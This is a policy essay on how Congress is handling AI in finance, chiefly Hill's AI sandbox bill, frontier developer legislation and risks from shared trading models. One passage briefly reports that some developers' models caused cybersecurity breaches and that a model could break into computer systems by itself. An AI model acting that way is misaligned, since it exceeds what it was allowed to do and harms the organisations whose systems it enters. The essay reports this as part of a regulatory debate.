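Hill would presumably answer that the bank remains responsible for whatever it buys. That gives banks a reason to choose carefully and to demand information from suppliers. A 1962 law also lets federal banking agencies examine some services that outside companies perform for banks. But a community bank with one branch has little power to make a leading AI developer explain its model, and the developer may not be able to explain it fully.

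Holding each bank responsible also does little about the risk from shared models that Federal Reserve officials had raised with the working group. Barr returned to this risk in his November speech, saying that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, pointed to the small number of technology providers. Even if every trading firm had tested its model properly and broken no rule, the market could still fall sharply if they all sold at once.

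The United States has a body for risks that cross the boundaries between regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis. The council could examine shared models without a new AI agency. Barr's attention to the subject is some evidence that the existing system can notice such risks. Barr (2026), in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, said this was his fourth speech in a year devoted only to AI. In the survey for the Federal Reserve's latest financial stability report, 87 percent of contacts named AI as a risk. Fixing the problem would be harder than noticing it if the fix requires changes by a company that sells models to everyone.

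### Risks that arise in the model

Some dangers exist before any bank or hospital has used a model. When Bessent and Powell called in the bank chiefs over Mythos, they could tell the banks to strengthen their defenses, but bank supervision gave the two officials no say over how Anthropic trained or tested the model. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that some of their models had caused cybersecurity breaches. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," Trahan responded in a post that CFO Dive quoted.

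This is the most serious objection to relying on sectoral regulation alone, and Congress has begun to consider laws aimed at developers. The Great American AI Act would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

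In July a bipartisan group introduced part of that draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models, and let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". By December 2026 there were three major proposals to create a frontier AI regulator in that department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law.

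Obernolte's work on a federal framework for developers was probably consistent with his own task force's principles. The task force told Congress to ask whether a problem was new, and the risk from a model that can break into computer systems by itself may well be. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a group that wanted stronger safety rules, had praised the report for recognizing such risks. A frontier regulator could oversee the few companies that build the most powerful models while bank regulators kept overseeing banks.

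Hill could accept that division without contradicting anything he said in 2024. His speech was mostly about firms that use AI, and his committee is responsible for finance. The August letter he signed opposed a single set of AI rules for every industry, but a regulator for a handful of developers would be much narrower. Whether Hill does accept the division is unknown. The quill pen argument can't settle the question, because an AI model may pose risks before a bank uses it, whereas a quill pen did not.

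### The speed of Congress

An incremental approach is supposed to help Congress keep up with AI, because small laws are easier to correct than large ones. Hill's remark about prime time supports this argument. If Congress had passed a comprehensive law in July 2024 on the assumption that AI made too many errors to act without a human, that law would already need rewriting to deal with agents.

A weakness of regulating AI in steps is that it depends on Congress to act. Dozens of AI bills were before the two chambers by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but introducing a bill does not change the law. Transformer reported that even if the SAFE AI Act, one of the three Commerce Department proposals, became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

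Critics have compared this approach with how Congress handled social media. Fazlullah warned in 2024 that waiting had left social media users unprotected. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Hill's committee in December 2025 that Congress had trusted social media companies to regulate themselves and that the public had been harmed as a result. Public Citizen's *From Principles to Policy* presents the testimony as a case for keeping state AI laws and giving regulators more resources to enforce the rules.

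Supporters of the incremental approach can answer that delay is less dangerous in finance than it was in social media, because finance already has strict laws and thousands of examiners, which social media lacked in its early years. That seems right for lending, where long-standing duties cover most of the problem even if regulators enforce them less than they once did. The argument is much less convincing for agents and frontier models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the task force's incremental approach but complained that it "completely punts" on the growing number of state laws. States have kept legislating while Congress considers its first steps, and they will write more of the country's AI policy the longer Congress takes.

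## From the sandbox recommendation to Hill's bill

Hill introduced a bill to create AI sandboxes four months before the task force recommended that Congress consider them. According to the House Financial Services Committee, he and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act on 5 August 2024, along with Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. Nine days later Hill signed the Republican letter to the Treasury that called for sandboxes.

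The first version of the bill can't have been based on the recommendations of the task force and the committee working group, because the task force had not yet reported and the working group's staff report did not recommend sandboxes. Mass Insider nevertheless describes the bill as rooted in those recommendations. If either influenced the other, Hill's bill probably influenced the task force report. The bill connects Hill to the sandbox recommendation more closely than the letter does, because he was a lead sponsor of the bill and only one of seven signatories to the letter. But it doesn't show who put the recommendation into the finance chapter.

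The task force and Hill seem to have had somewhat different kinds of sandbox in mind. The task force asked Congress to consider sandboxes that could let regulators experiment with AI applications. The SEC, for instance, might test a tool for spotting insider trading before relying on it. Hill's bill would let companies experiment. A bank could offer its customers a new AI product while its regulator waived or altered a rule that would normally apply. The recommendation is broad enough to cover both ideas, but the task force did not ask Congress to make agencies waive any rules.

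### Who could apply, and for what

Hill reintroduced the bill on 29 July 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) would require seven federal agencies to set up an "AI Innovation Lab" or give the job to an existing office. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Comptroller of the Currency, the National Credit Union Administration, the SEC, the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Any company that one of these agencies regulates could apply to test a financial product or service that makes "substantial use" of AI. The bill does not cover insurance.

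The central part of an application is an "alternative compliance strategy". The company names a regulation that it wants the agency to waive or modify, and proposes another way of complying. It has to explain why the alternative is essential to its operation and how it would manage the risks of the project. It also has to explain how the project would:

- serve the public interest, improve access to a financial product, or protect consumers or investors;
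- make the company more efficient, innovative, competitive or secure, or better at managing risk or following rules;
- avoid endangering the financial system or national security;
- remain consistent with the purposes of the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing.

The company must propose an end date and limits on the project's size and growth, and submit a business plan and an estimate of the economic impact.

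### How a small bank's trial might go

Suppose a state-chartered, single-branch bank supervised by the FDIC wants to use a supplier's AI model to decide on car loans. Neither the bank nor the supplier can say exactly why the model turns down a particular applicant, but Regulation B requires specific and accurate reasons. The bank proposes to send each rejected applicant an estimate of the main reasons and to have a loan officer reconsider any refusal on request. It offers to stop after 2,000 applications or 18 months.

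The CFPB, not the FDIC, wrote Regulation B, so the bill as introduced would require the bank to apply to both agencies, and the trial could start only if both approved. The bank could easily show that 2,000 car loans do not threaten the financial system, but it might find it harder to explain why estimated reasons are essential to its operation.

The agencies would have 120 days to decide and could take another 120. If the bank showed that its application "more likely than not" met the requirements, they would have to approve it, though they could attach conditions. If they refused, they would have to give their reasons in writing and could not take enforcement action over the proposed project for 30 days. The bank could then revise its application, but it could resubmit no more than two applications substantially similar to the denied one.

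Under the bill as introduced, an application would count as approved if the agencies used the extra time and still had not decided. An understaffed agency could therefore grant a waiver that nobody had assessed. The committee may since have removed the clause. In *Sandbox or Quicksand*, a policy brief from the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, Woodall (2026) attacks the amended bill at length for making approval too easy but does not mention automatic approval.

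During the trial, the agencies could enforce the rule on reasons only as the bank's plan set out. The bank would still have to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the introduced bill lets agencies waive regulations but not Acts of Congress. Woodall describes the amended bill as covering statutes too, which would be a much larger exemption. The introduced bill does not mention lawsuits by customers, so a court might have to decide whether the waiver protected the bank if a rejected applicant sued.

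Suppose that after six months the model is turning down far more people from one neighborhood than their finances seem to justify. The agencies could act if the bank had broken the terms of its plan, and they would keep their ordinary powers against fraud and unsafe banking practices. Otherwise, under the bill as introduced, they would have to ask a federal court to stop the trial because it presents an "immediate danger" to consumers or a broader risk, such as one to financial markets or the deposit insurance fund. The amended bill also allows them to issue a cease-and-desist order against a project that is causing "unmitigable or irreparable harm".

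Woodall objects that by then it is too late, and biased lending is a good example. A bank can reconsider a loan it wrongly denied, so a court might not call the harm irreparable, even if the applicant has gone without a car for months.

But he goes too far in arguing that regulators would have no authority to impose the limits a risky project needs, because the bill lets them add their own conditions when they approve an application. They could presumably tell the bank to compare refusals across neighborhoods every month and stop lending with the model if the gap passed a certain size, though the bill doesn't require them to.

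The bill would require agencies to write rules under which a trial lasts at least a year and can be extended. The bill sets no maximum length. When a trial ends, the ordinary regulation would apply again. Each agency would report to Congress on its trials every year, starting two years after the bill became law, but could not name the companies.

### The vote and the committee's changes

Torres again joined Hill as a sponsor in 2025, with Steil and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. Rounds and Heinrich introduced the U.S. Senate companion bill, the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. The Trump administration had just endorsed sandboxes in its AI Action Plan, and Rounds welcomed the support.

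The Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 33 votes to 19 on 13 May 2026, according to America's Credit Unions' *Credit union-backed fraud, AI bills clear House committee* (2026). The bill had sponsors from both parties, and Mass Insider describes its support as strong and bipartisan, but more than a third of those voting opposed it. Three bills on fraud and financial crime passed in the same session with only one "no" vote among them. Hill told the committee that the day's bills would promote innovation, strengthen consumer protection and keep regulation up to date. Mass Insider doesn't quote any of the 19 members who voted against Hill's bill, so their reasons are unclear.

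The committee sent the bill to the full House with an amendment on 24 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act*, 2026). According to Woodall, the amendment gave the CFPB the same role as other regulators in overseeing banks' test projects, which the earlier text had denied it. It also added language on cybersecurity and allowed agencies to write privacy rules "as appropriate". Applicants would have to describe any applicable risk assessments, testing and monitoring, which the introduced text did not require.

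On 22 July, senators put a version of the sandbox into their negotiated text of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a much larger bill on cryptocurrency. Woodall reports that the Senate version lacks the privacy language, the cease-and-desist power and the CFPB's larger role, all of which were modest improvements. Attaching the sandbox to the crypto bill could get it through Congress without a separate vote, but with fewer protections. No record of a House floor vote on Hill's own bill has turned up.

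### Would sandboxes help?

Hill's bill would address the uncertainty that made many banks hesitate to use new models. Before launching a product, a bank would get a written decision and know which rules applied and in what form. Small banks might gain the most, since they have fewer lawyers to predict what an examiner will accept.

Supporters also expect regulators to learn from the trials. Torres called the labs "a safe and structured way" for regulators to engage with new technology. The American Fintech Council's *AFC Letter of Support for Legislation Advancing AI Innovation* (2026) makes the same case and adds that sandboxes in Europe, Britain and the Asia-Pacific region have attracted investment and talent, though it gives no figures. The Council was particularly pleased that the bill "requires agencies to actively engage" with companies in the labs, but the introduced text does not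 say what an agency must do once a trial is running. Woodall makes the same criticism of the amended version, and he seems to be right on this point. A bank's regular examiners would presumably still visit, but they might not collect the evidence needed to judge the experiment.

In December 2025 a coalition of consumer, civil rights, labor and technology groups wrote to Hill's committee to oppose the bill. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that signed the letter along with 64 others, quotes the coalition's warning that financial firms would keep most of the benefits of AI and "force their customers and the economy to bear the burdens". According to Woodall's brief, companies would not have to tell customers that they were part of a test or let them opt out, and the public could not comment on applications. Projects would also not have to meet fair lending standards.

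Woodall's most interesting objection is that the bill rewards companies for using AI. If a bank can get relief from a rule only by making "substantial use" of AI, it has a reason to put AI into a product that does not need it. He adds that a practice could be illegal for a person but allowed for an AI system. This is hard to reconcile with Hill's quill pen argument, because under his bill only a lender that uses AI can ask to have a rule waived.

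Hill could reply that the exception is temporary and that the lender still has to propose another way of complying. Some rules assume that a person made the decision, and it may be worth finding out whether a different rule would protect borrowers just as well. This is a good defense of modifying a rule, but a weaker defense of waiving one altogether, which the bill also allows.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who proposed a separate sandbox for AI developers, offered a different defense. Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* quotes him as saying that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass" and that people using AI must follow the same laws as everyone else. Public Citizen said his proposal amounted to "corporate immunity". Cruz's defense would not work well for Hill's bill, because a company applies to a lab to follow a different rule from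 everyone else for a while.

Woodall also argues that financial companies don't need waivers because they already use AI while obeying existing law. That shows that many uses of AI fit the current rules, but not that all useful ones do. Agencies would decide which applications deserve a waiver, and he thinks their current leaders are too close to the industry to decide well. A more skeptical agency could use the same bill to run small trials with strict conditions. Congress could make the program depend less on who runs the agencies by requiring them to include fair lending tests in every credit trial and to publish each waiver. Other lenders and outside researchers could then learn more from the trials.

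### Other bills that followed the report

The AI PLAN Act, the bill on misuse of AI that Hill backed at the May markup, would have the Treasury and the Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce jointly assess the risks that AI-enabled financial crime poses to the economy and national security. They would also recommend legislation and set out good practice for government and business. The American Fintech Council liked that Congress would study the threat before legislating on it, an approach close to the task force's incremental one. The bill would not itself impose new duties on banks or developers.

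A third bill from the same session is closer to the task force's recommendation on small firms. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, wrote the Bank Fraud Technology Advancement Act, which would have regulators study how banks use AI to detect fraud and what stops smaller banks from using it. The regulators would report to Congress within 18 months. The bill would also authorize a voluntary pilot program to give community banks and credit unions better access to the technology.

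Lieu and Obernolte tried to take up many of the task force's proposals at once in their *American Leadership in AI Act*, which Lieu introduced on 27 April 2026. The act's first title covers standards, testing and evaluation, and includes a section on the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In a joint statement quoted by PYMNTS (2026), the two said they looked forward to working with their "former Task Force colleagues" on the package.

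The House referred the bill to seven committees on the day Lieu introduced it, and Congress Docket's *American Leadership in AI Act* lists no action after that. PYMNTS said the bill looked like a placeholder for the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Any of these bills not enacted by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
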